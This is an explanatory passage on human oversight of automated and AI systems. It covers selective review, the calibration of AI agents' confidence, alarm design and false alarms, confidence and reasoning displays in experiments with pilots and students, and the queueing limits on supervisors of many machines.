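Suppose an office uses software to read handwritten forms, and a clerk reviews some of them. The software reads 70% of smudged forms correctly, and the clerk reads 72%. For old-fashioned handwriting, the figures are 85% and 98%. Ranking by p would send the clerk the smudged forms, where a hundred reviews would produce about two more correct readings. A system that had learned how accurate the clerk is on each type of form would send the old-fashioned handwriting instead, for a gain of about 13 correct readings per hundred reviews.

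This approach requires records of how well reviewers handle different kinds of case, and those records may become misleading when the staff change. Developers also have to decide how to train the system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, distinguishes between training the predictor before the part that rejects cases and training both together. Training them together could fit the predictor more closely to the cases it will keep, but a change of reviewer might then require retraining both.

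Robots can face a similar choice when someone gives them an ambiguous instruction. Chatrath and colleagues cite planners that request human help when they are uncertain. One way to build such a planner uses conformal prediction, the method described earlier for producing a set of possible answers that usually contains the correct one:

1. Developers collect 99 past instructions for which they know the right action, and record the probability that the planner gave to that action each time.
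2. They find a threshold that the right action reached in 90 of the 99 cases. Suppose it is 20%.
3. For each new instruction, the planner keeps every action with a probability of at least 20%.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

If someone says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups on the table, the planner might give them 50% and 45%. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If there is only one cup, the planner might give it 95%, and the robot fetches it.

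As long as new instructions resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right action at least 90% of the time on average. But the robot's unaided actions could still be wrong more than 10% of the time. In 1,000 instructions, the set could leave out the right action 100 times. If the robot acts alone on 400 instructions and all 100 failures are among them, a quarter of its unaided actions will be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. A planner that is poor at telling right actions from wrong ones may have to ask about almost everything.

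### Confidence estimates from AI agents

Recent experiments suggest that agents' confidence is a poor guide to their success unless developers train it for that purpose. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished change to the code:

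| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were very overconfident, and their estimates distinguished successes from failures only slightly better than chance. The estimates tended to do this better before there was a solution to inspect, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may reassure the agent that inspects it.

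Telling the second agent to find bugs improved calibration across all the tasks, and AUROC rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, although these gains were not statistically significant. AUROC did not rise for GPT, whose estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that added a field to a search. The agent told to find bugs noticed that later code would still leave the field out and gave 25%, and the change did fail. The more critical review cost more than twice as much per task.

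Ideally, a supervisor would know that a run is going wrong before it ends. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell for successful runs as well as failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in long tasks, where agents' confidence averaged 77% halfway through but only 31% of the runs succeeded. With all three ways of asking for confidence, predictions were weak early in the run and much better near the end. A late warning still lets a person reject the finished work, but the agent may already have sent an email or changed a database.

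*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why accurate confidence in each step would not solve this problem. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step is 95% likely to be right, and one wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the agent will succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If the errors all occur in the same runs, it will succeed 95% of the time, and if no two ever occur in the same run, only 50%. The 95% confidence in each step is accurate in all three cases. Agents can also recover from a wrong step, for example by repeating a failed search, which makes the task's chance of success even harder to predict.

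Hathidara therefore trained agents to predict the outcome of the whole run. After each run, the method rewarded the confidence stated at each step according to how close it was to the result. On recorded runs, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, depending on the environment. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful runs more than four times as often as the average step.

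Some of this improvement may come from the step number and the length of the output rather than from self-knowledge. A prediction based only on these two factors scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so it did contain other information. The comparison suggests that developers should try the simplest possible predictor before they train a more complex one.

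In live tests, the trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its predictions could be enough for a supervisor who wants to give the hardest tasks to people, but they would be less helpful for deciding whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. The experiments used fairly small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

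### What better discrimination is worth

READY, a framework from Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, expresses differences in discrimination as amounts of human work. Sixteen AI systems each answered the same 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. Answers with confidence at or above a threshold went through automatically, and the rest counted as going to a clinician. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test whether the system and clinician together met a reliability target.

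Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference that would add 96 reviews in 1,000 audits. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to discrimination, measured by AUROC, which was 0.601 for GPT-5.4 and 0.681 for Sonnet 5. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to AUROC, so an organisation cannot use an accuracy ranking to predict how much review a system will need.

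No clinician reviewed the answers in this experiment. The researchers instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, whichever cases the threshold selected. In practice, the cases that confuse the system may also be harder for people. The 90% assumption matters less for Sonnet 5, which would still meet the target if clinicians got about 68% of reviewed cases right, than for GPT-5.4, which would need them to get about 81% right.

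The review percentages are also higher than needed to reach 76% on average. To allow for an unlucky sample, the researchers aimed for 81% when choosing thresholds and then required statistical evidence that the true figure was at least 76%. The estimated reliability was 85.6% with Sonnet 5 and 82.8% with GPT-5.4. Reviewing the same number of answers at random would have given roughly 78% and 80%. By this rough calculation, using the model's confidence to choose which answers to review added about eight percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about three for GPT-5.4.

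The five-point margin raised the share of chosen thresholds that passed the test on new cases from 46% to 95%. An organisation that picks whichever threshold looks best on past cases, without testing it on others, could easily overestimate how reliable its process will be.

A signal can also be too coarse to use well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence levels across all its answers, and the only threshold that met the researchers' target sent every answer to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3, and its signal was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a person had to review 61.9% of Qwen's answers, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

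### Selective reading of mammograms

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden's breast-cancer screening programme, tested selective review by real experts. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray) in the programme. In one group, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. In the other group, two radiologists read each examination as usual, without AI.

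In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported results for about 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the double-reading group. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the double-reading group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

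Some cancers found in screening might never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily better. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, either because the last screening missed them or because they were not yet visible. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. This met the trial's standard for being no worse, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

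These results cannot show how much the selection contributed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, distinguishes software that decides how many people read an image from software that only annotates it. MASAI's software did both, because it also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10. The radiologists also saw the risk score, which may have affected how carefully they looked. Selection can account for the reduced workload, but the marks or the scores could explain some or all of the additional cancers detected.

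MASAI was also more cautious than the benefits office, because a radiologist read even the lowest-risk examinations. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, a trade-press article, describes a retrospective study of a less cautious arrangement, in which AI dismissed apparently normal examinations and helped radiologists read the rest. Together, AI and radiologists detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for AI alone. In one dataset, AI could have dismissed 63% of the examinations. But researchers calculated these results from old images, and radiologists may read the remaining examinations differently if they know that no one will read most of the examinations.

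Removing the only reader would be riskier than removing the second one, because the score identifies some cancers better than others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of interval cancers, so it improved mostly at selecting cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, and no reader could have found those.

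## Showing operators how far to trust the automation

An estimate of how likely the automation is to be wrong helps a supervisor only if the display presents it in a form people use well. The simplest display is an alarm, which shows only whether something may be wrong. More detailed displays show how confident the automation is or how it reached its answer.

### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, most warnings can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a refinery alarm detects 95% of failures and sounds in only 5% of normal cases. If 1% of cases are failures, then in 10,000 cases the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 normal cases, so only about 16% of its alarms are real.

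Researchers call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate:

share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

For the same alarm, this share varies greatly with the base rate:

| Base rate of failure | Real alarms in 10,000 cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
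| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

Silence is much more trustworthy. At a 1% base rate, the alarm stays silent in 9,410 cases, and only five of those are failures.

Designers can raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds only when the evidence is stronger. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, raising it until half of the alarms were real would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 80, but the alarm would then catch only about 81 of the 100 failures. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) explain in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that designers often choose a low threshold to avoid missing anything critical, which inevitably produces many false alarms.

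They also cite experiments in which people responded slowly to alarms, or ignored them, when fewer than half were real. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. Responding slowly or not at all can be costly, because under the escalation rule from the previous section, an alarm can be worth responding to even when most alarms are false. If an unattended failure costs £200, each £10 response to the refinery's alarm prevents an expected loss of about £32 (16% of £200).

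### Compliance and reliance

An alarm affects what operators do both when it sounds and when it is silent. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means relaxing when there is none. For example, an operator who complies responds to a pump alarm by going to look at the pump. An operator who relies on the alarm does other work while it is silent and doesn't check the pump's gauges.

In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. An operator who has responded to ten false alarms may ignore the next alarm but still assume nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. After the alarm misses a leak, the operator may start checking the gauges again, which takes time from other work.

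Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people acted on alarms without checking them more often when more of the alarms were real (regression slope 0.74). They also relied on the absence of an alarm more often when it was more likely to mean that nothing was wrong (slope 0.89). If both quantities are percentages, a slope of 0.74 means that when ten more of every 100 alarms are real, people act on about seven more of every 100 without checking.

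Operators can also cross-check the automation by looking at other information before deciding. Participants in these experiments cross-checked more when the automation performed worse. They seemed to respond more strongly to failures to alert than to false alarms, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

In his own experiment, Schuler had 125 people search images for threats with an imperfect aid while also doing a tracking task. They learned from feedback, and adjusted how they responded to alarms separately from how they responded when there was no alarm. They also gave up some search accuracy to free attention for tracking, so missed threats were not necessarily a sign of complacency.

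It is less clear whether false alarms or misses do more harm. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes data from a flight simulation by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. Two of the aids in the simulation were 60% reliable overall. One caught every event but gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases without an event. People using it performed more than two standard deviations worse on both measures than people with no aid. The other aid never gave a false alarm but missed 80% of events. People using that aid did about one standard deviation worse than people with no aid on one measure and slightly better on the other.

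By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. They concluded that the systems that harm performance are those that tend to miss events.

The difference might come from how often people can rely on the alarm's silence. If an alarm misses almost nothing, people can ignore the monitored process until the alarm sounds, which helps if they have other work. But they can rarely do so if it sounds in 80% of normal cases.

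### Are aids below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. According to Rein and colleagues' description of the method, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. The people could see all the raw information themselves and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon generally scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), which suggests that less reliable aids are more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

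An aid can be worse than nothing, even though people can ignore it. Busy people may rely on a poor aid to save attention for other work, and even an aid they distrust takes time to read.

Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They repeated the earlier analysis using the size of each difference instead of its statistical significance, which depends partly on how many people took part. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65% accuracy, close to the earlier estimate. However, the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which includes aids that are right less than half the time.

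Only two of the 12 studies found that any aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and the other ten studies alone would not have produced a crossing point. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. For example, a 67% reliable aid improved performance on an artificial visual search task by about three standard deviations, while people in a simulation of operating an uninhabited aircraft did slightly, though not significantly, worse with an 80% reliable aid than without one. In a driving study by Lehto and colleagues, experienced drivers did about one standard deviation better with an aid than without it, even though the aid was 71% reliable and only 56% of its alarms were real.

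"70% reliable" can also describe very different aids. The refinery alarm is 95% reliable because it is correct in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, yet five in six of its alarms are false. A broken alarm that never sounded would be 99% reliable by the same measure. The conflict tool passed the 65% mark when Rein and colleagues counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and fell short when they counted none of them.

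The estimate also leaves out how well people perform alone. An aid that is right 70% of the time can do much more for someone who would otherwise be right 55% of the time than for someone who would be right 95% of the time.

More recent evidence shows that even a worthless aid can slow people down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students decide as quickly as possible whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time. The second aid was no better than a coin toss, so the students should have ignored it, but they responded more slowly with it than when they worked alone. The better aid did not significantly change their speed, although it was useful for the difficult shapes.

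Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid misled them, taking this as a sign that they were not engaging with the task. But following wrong advice is one of the main ways an aid causes harm, so the exclusions may have made the aid seem safer than it was. In a second experiment, they mixed aids of different reliability at random. Reliability then had less influence on performance, which fits the earlier evidence that trust can spread between functions.

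The 70% figure is therefore useful mainly as a reason to test a weak aid against no aid, since an aid on either side of the threshold could help or do harm in a particular job.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm, often called a likelihood alarm, has several levels that show how likely a real event is. For example, a yellow light might mean that a failure is possible and a red light that it is very likely. Operators can then respond to nearly every red light without treating every yellow one the same way.

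Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an early version of likelihood alarms in 1988. People did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers and judging whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the demands on it. The experiment had only four participants, so it suggests the idea was worth pursuing but is weaker evidence that it works.

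Wiczorek and colleagues compared alarms with two, three and four levels, counting the green "ok" light as one. They asked 44 master's students to order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The students could order a repair after an alert, but they couldn't inspect the container first. All three systems gave the same 68 alerts and differed only in how they graded them:

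| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were real | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alarm levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. Adding levels did not significantly reduce the number of faulty containers they left unrepaired, which would usually be the more dangerous mistake.

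Students lost two points each time they repaired a good container or failed to repair a faulty one, so their best policy was to repair only when an alert was more likely real than false. With two levels, that meant ignoring every alert, which would have caused about 29 errors. With three levels, responding only to red alerts would have caused about 17. Four levels would also have caused about 17 errors at best, because amber alerts were equally likely to be real or false, so responding to them would not have helped on average.

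The students' response rates imply roughly 35, 22 and 18 errors for the three systems. The fourth level therefore brought the students closer to the best result, although it would not have helped a perfect decision-maker. With three levels, students acted on about a quarter of the yellow alerts, even though each repair was more likely to be wrong than right.

Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that the number of levels may not have caused the improvement. Students almost always ignored yellow in the four-level system, so they may have treated it as green. If so, a two-level alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. By the same calculation, it would give 34 alerts, 23 of them real, and a student who responded to all of them would make 17 errors.

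An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey used the same kind of task. Students responded to about 70% of alarms from a two-level system, compared with 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings from a three-level system. The three-level system also improved performance in the ordering task, unlike in the later study. When students could inspect containers before deciding, they made fewer errors with both systems. Inspections reduced the number of orders they completed only with the two-level system, presumably because the three-level system let students save their inspections for doubtful cases.

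Real failures are usually much rarer than 30%, so almost all of an industrial alarm's yellow warnings could be false. Operators who learned to ignore them would usually be right, but they would miss any failure that produced only a yellow light.

### Confidence displays for pilots in icing conditions

An aid that gives advice can also display its current confidence, which can matter a great deal when wrong advice is dangerous. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier simulator study of ice on aircraft, showed this danger with 27 pilots who flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that recommended what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially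 if the display recommended an action.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would cope better if they knew when to doubt an automated aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. The aid, a neural network, helped them detect and handle icing. Fifteen knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

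The pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. In a stall, an aircraft loses lift and can drop suddenly. These pilots also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it did not work, which suggests that they were less committed to the system's original advice.

However, several pilots who used the display said they rejected all low-confidence advice instead of judging each piece on its merits, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). This was a good general policy, because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice. But these pilots also rejected the low-confidence advice that was correct.

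### Confidence labels and reasoning in mission planning

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a confidence display in a different kind of task. They gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a boat. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain along the route could alter a vehicle's scores on these factors.

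A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right in 75% of missions. The researchers varied two features of its display:

- **Reasoning.** For 100 missions, students saw only how the Recommender weighted the three factors. For the other 100, they also saw the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. If it had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a student could find the error by comparing the graph with the map.
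- **Confidence.** For 67 of the students, a label stated that the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 students saw no label.

The average results were:

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, no label | 85% | 72% | 11.9 seconds |
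| Full reasoning, no label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 seconds |
| Weights only, with label | 87% | 72% | 11.4 seconds |
| Full reasoning, with label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 seconds |

Showing the reasoning helped students accept more of the right advice, but it did not help them reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Students also decided faster overall and reported a lower workload. In an average set of 100 missions, students without labels accepted about 68 of the 75 correct recommendations when they saw the full reasoning and 64 when they saw only the weights. They rejected about 18 of the 25 wrong ones in either case.

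The confidence labels did not improve any measure overall, although students clearly paid attention to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students took longer to decide and rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its correct advice, 87% instead of 91%.

Students might have done just as well by checking the "highly confident" recommendations less. Their acceptance and rejection rates imply that they chose correctly in about 88% of the missions with that label, while accepting every recommendation unchecked would have given 90%. Checking was much more useful in the "somewhat confident" missions, where they chose correctly about 82% of the time and accepting every recommendation would have given only 60%.

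The Recommender may have added little accuracy when students saw only the weights. Students were right about 83% of the time in their practice missions without it, roughly as often as they later were with it. Practice could have improved their unaided performance by then, so the aid may even have lowered their accuracy. This is another reason not to assume that a 75% reliable aid must help because its reliability exceeds 70%.

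### Willingness to accept advice and ability to judge it

A display can change how willing people are to accept advice, or it can improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Suppose H is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. If z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, then:

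ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

willingness: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means the person is better at telling them apart. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice.

The following example shows why the difference matters. The last two columns give the share of correct decisions when there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right choice:

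| Operator | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | Correct decisions if 75% of advice is right | Correct decisions if 25% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| More sceptical | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | 79% | 77% |
| Better at judging | 90% | 24% | 2.0 | 86.5% | 79.5% |

The sceptical operator accepts wrong advice less often than the original operator, but also accepts right advice less often. This is harmful when most of the advice is right and very helpful when most of it is wrong. The operator with better judgement does better than the original operator in both situations.

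In the mission experiment, showing the reasoning to students without confidence labels improved their ability to judge advice (d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18) but also made them more willing to accept it (c fell from −0.23 to −0.40). The first change reduced acceptance of wrong advice and the second increased it, which explains why students did not reject more wrong advice. Students with labels were much more willing to accept "highly confident" advice (c = −0.53) than "somewhat confident" advice (c = −0.23), but d′ did not differ significantly between the two.

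*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) found a similar shift in willingness to report a target. Forty-one students looked at a simulated radar image for one second, then received an aid's estimate of the probability that it contained a target. With clear images, they wrongly reported a target in 36% of empty images when they had no aid, 26% when the aid's estimate was 25%, and 63% when it was 75%.

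Some of this shift was sensible, because targets were more common when the estimate was higher. But students' willingness also depended, less sensibly, on how the researchers described the aid. They told some students that it was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although its estimates were equally accurate in both cases. When the images were poor and the estimate was 75%, students reported a target in about 20 of 24 images with the "advanced" aid and 18 with the "obsolete" one. A display's description or appearance can therefore affect how people use a number that means the same thing.

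### Why the findings conflict

Changing how willing a person is to accept advice is useful when the advice varies enough in quality. In a choice between two options, advice that is right 25% of the time is a good reason to choose the other option, but advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth accepting unless the person finds a specific fault with it. The low-confidence display in the icing study therefore often justified a different decision, whereas the "somewhat confident" label mainly justified checking the advice more closely.

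The formulas above suggest how much each kind of label could have helped. This estimate assumes a choice between two options, an even split of advice between the two labels, and a d′ of 1.8, about the students' level. Ideal use of labels that mean 60% and 90% would raise the share of correct decisions from about 85% to 87%. With labels that mean 25% and 89%, the share would rise from about 82% to 89%. Even students who used the mission labels perfectly would have gained little, so the lack of an overall benefit does not show that people cannot use confidence information.

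The experiments also differed in how much other work people had:

| Experiment | How often the signal was right at its lowest and highest levels | Other work at the same time | Overall benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and colleagues, three levels | 29% and 88% | Ordering chemicals | Fewer wrong decisions |
| McGuirl and Sarter | 25% and 89% | Flying the aircraft | Fewer stalls |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 60% and 90% | None | None |

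Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when other tasks leave them less time to check advice. This would fit all three results, but so would the explanation based on how informative the labels were. The studies also differed in other ways, such as who they tested. McGuirl and Sarter used experienced pilots, while the other two studies used students.

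Experiments by Bartlett and McCarley fit both explanations. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe them, participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. None of these formats improved their use of the aid. This fits one explanation because participants had no second task. It fits the other because an aid that always chooses the more likely colour should rarely be less than 50% confident, so its certainty would seldom be a reason to choose the other colour. An experiment that gave people "60%" and "90%" labels along with a demanding second task could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

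Both explanations depend on the stated confidence being accurate. Kaddour and colleagues obtained overconfident estimates from AI agents, and displaying those estimates would encourage people to accept work they should usually reject.

Showing the automation's reasoning has a different weakness, which is that people have to examine it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people a similar mission task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). The Recommender was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others, and its display showed either a medium or a high amount of reasoning. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the information behind the advice was accurate, so they could not get full credit by guessing.

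People with the 65% reliable aid tended to reject too much of its correct advice, and showing them more of its reasoning eliminated this problem. People with the 90% reliable aid tended to accept its wrong advice, and showing them more of its reasoning did not help. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that this second group may have checked the advice less because the aid was usually right. They could then miss its mistakes even though the display contained the evidence needed to find them.

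Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that combining the two displays would solve this problem, because students would examine the reasoning more carefully when confidence was low. They found no sign that it did. Full reasoning improved d′ by a similar amount whether or not students also saw confidence labels. When the Recommender was highly confident but wrong, students accepted about a third of its advice even if they could see the full reasoning.

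Displays of reasoning may be more useful to experts than these results suggest. Tatasciore and colleagues cite more realistic studies of people who supervised automated driving, nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which generally found that such displays improved performance. But Tatasciore and colleagues recommend caution when decisions are urgent. Even with the full reasoning on screen, the students in their own study took more than ten seconds to reach a correct decision, and a driver may have only one or two.

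## Responding in time: queues, takeover and practice

Unlike the students in the mission-planning experiment, most supervisors have other work to do when a warning appears. Before they can act, they have to become free, rebuild their understanding of the situation, and work out what is wrong.

Suppose a refinery tank will overflow 12 minutes after an alarm sounds. The operator spends six minutes finishing another job, two finding out what the tank and its pumps have been doing, three tracing the fault to a stuck valve, and three closing the valve by hand. That takes 14 minutes, two minutes too long. A display that halved the time needed to trace the fault would still leave the operator half a minute late. A colleague who was free when the alarm sounded would finish with four minutes to spare.

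### One person, many machines

Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can keep working. They estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six. While the person helps one robot, the other five work, and the next one needs help just as the person becomes free.

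Real robots don't need help at such regular intervals. If the working and helping times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model predicts that a robot will wait nearly three minutes for help, and that about four of the six robots will be working at any moment instead of five. Sometimes three robots will need help at once, and at other times none will, leaving the person idle 19% of the time.

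The estimate also leaves out the time a person needs to switch between robots. If it takes a minute to work out where a robot is and what it was trying to do, the interaction time rises to three minutes and the fan-out falls to about four.

A machine may also need help before anyone realises it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added all these delays to a simulation of one person supervising several uninhabited aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft the person could handle fell by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused more of the delay than queues or switching did. Even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

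Fan-out is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a staffing level. It also doesn't account for the harm a delay could do. A three-minute delay is usually acceptable for a parcel but not for an aircraft heading towards a mountain.

### Why waits grow so quickly

The simplest queueing model has one person who handles requests one at a time. Requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, s. If the person is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before help begins is:

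wait = s × u/(1 − u)

With two-minute requests, the person can handle at most 30 an hour. The wait becomes very long well before that point:

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Increasing the load from 20 requests an hour to 28 adds 40% to the work but makes the average wait seven times as long. A supervisor can't use a quiet ten minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, so a busy spell creates a backlog that only later idle time can clear. Idle time keeps the waits short, so a manager who adds machines because a supervisor is idle for a third of the time will make the waits longer.

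If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply.

Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue. Ten people who together receive 200 requests an hour are each as busy as one person who receives 20, but the average wait is only about six seconds because at least one of them is usually free.

However, this assumes that requests arrive independently. Machines that run the same software, use the same network or drive through the same storm can all need help at the same moment. Suppose the ten people supervise 200 machines that each need help once an hour. If a power cut makes every machine need help at once, each person has 20 requests to work through. The average wait is 19 minutes, and the last machines wait 38, even though the number of requests in that hour hasn't changed. To keep the average wait to four minutes, the organisation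 would need about 40 people, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

An organisation that plans its staffing from average demand will be least prepared for failures with a shared cause, because many machines can need help at once. It can prepare by keeping extra people on call, making the machines safe while they wait for help, or reducing the number of requests they send.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

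Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had to deal with this problem in December 2025. Its cars can ask a remote assistance agent for advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer specific questions rather than continuously monitoring the cars, and the car's software can accept or reject their answers.

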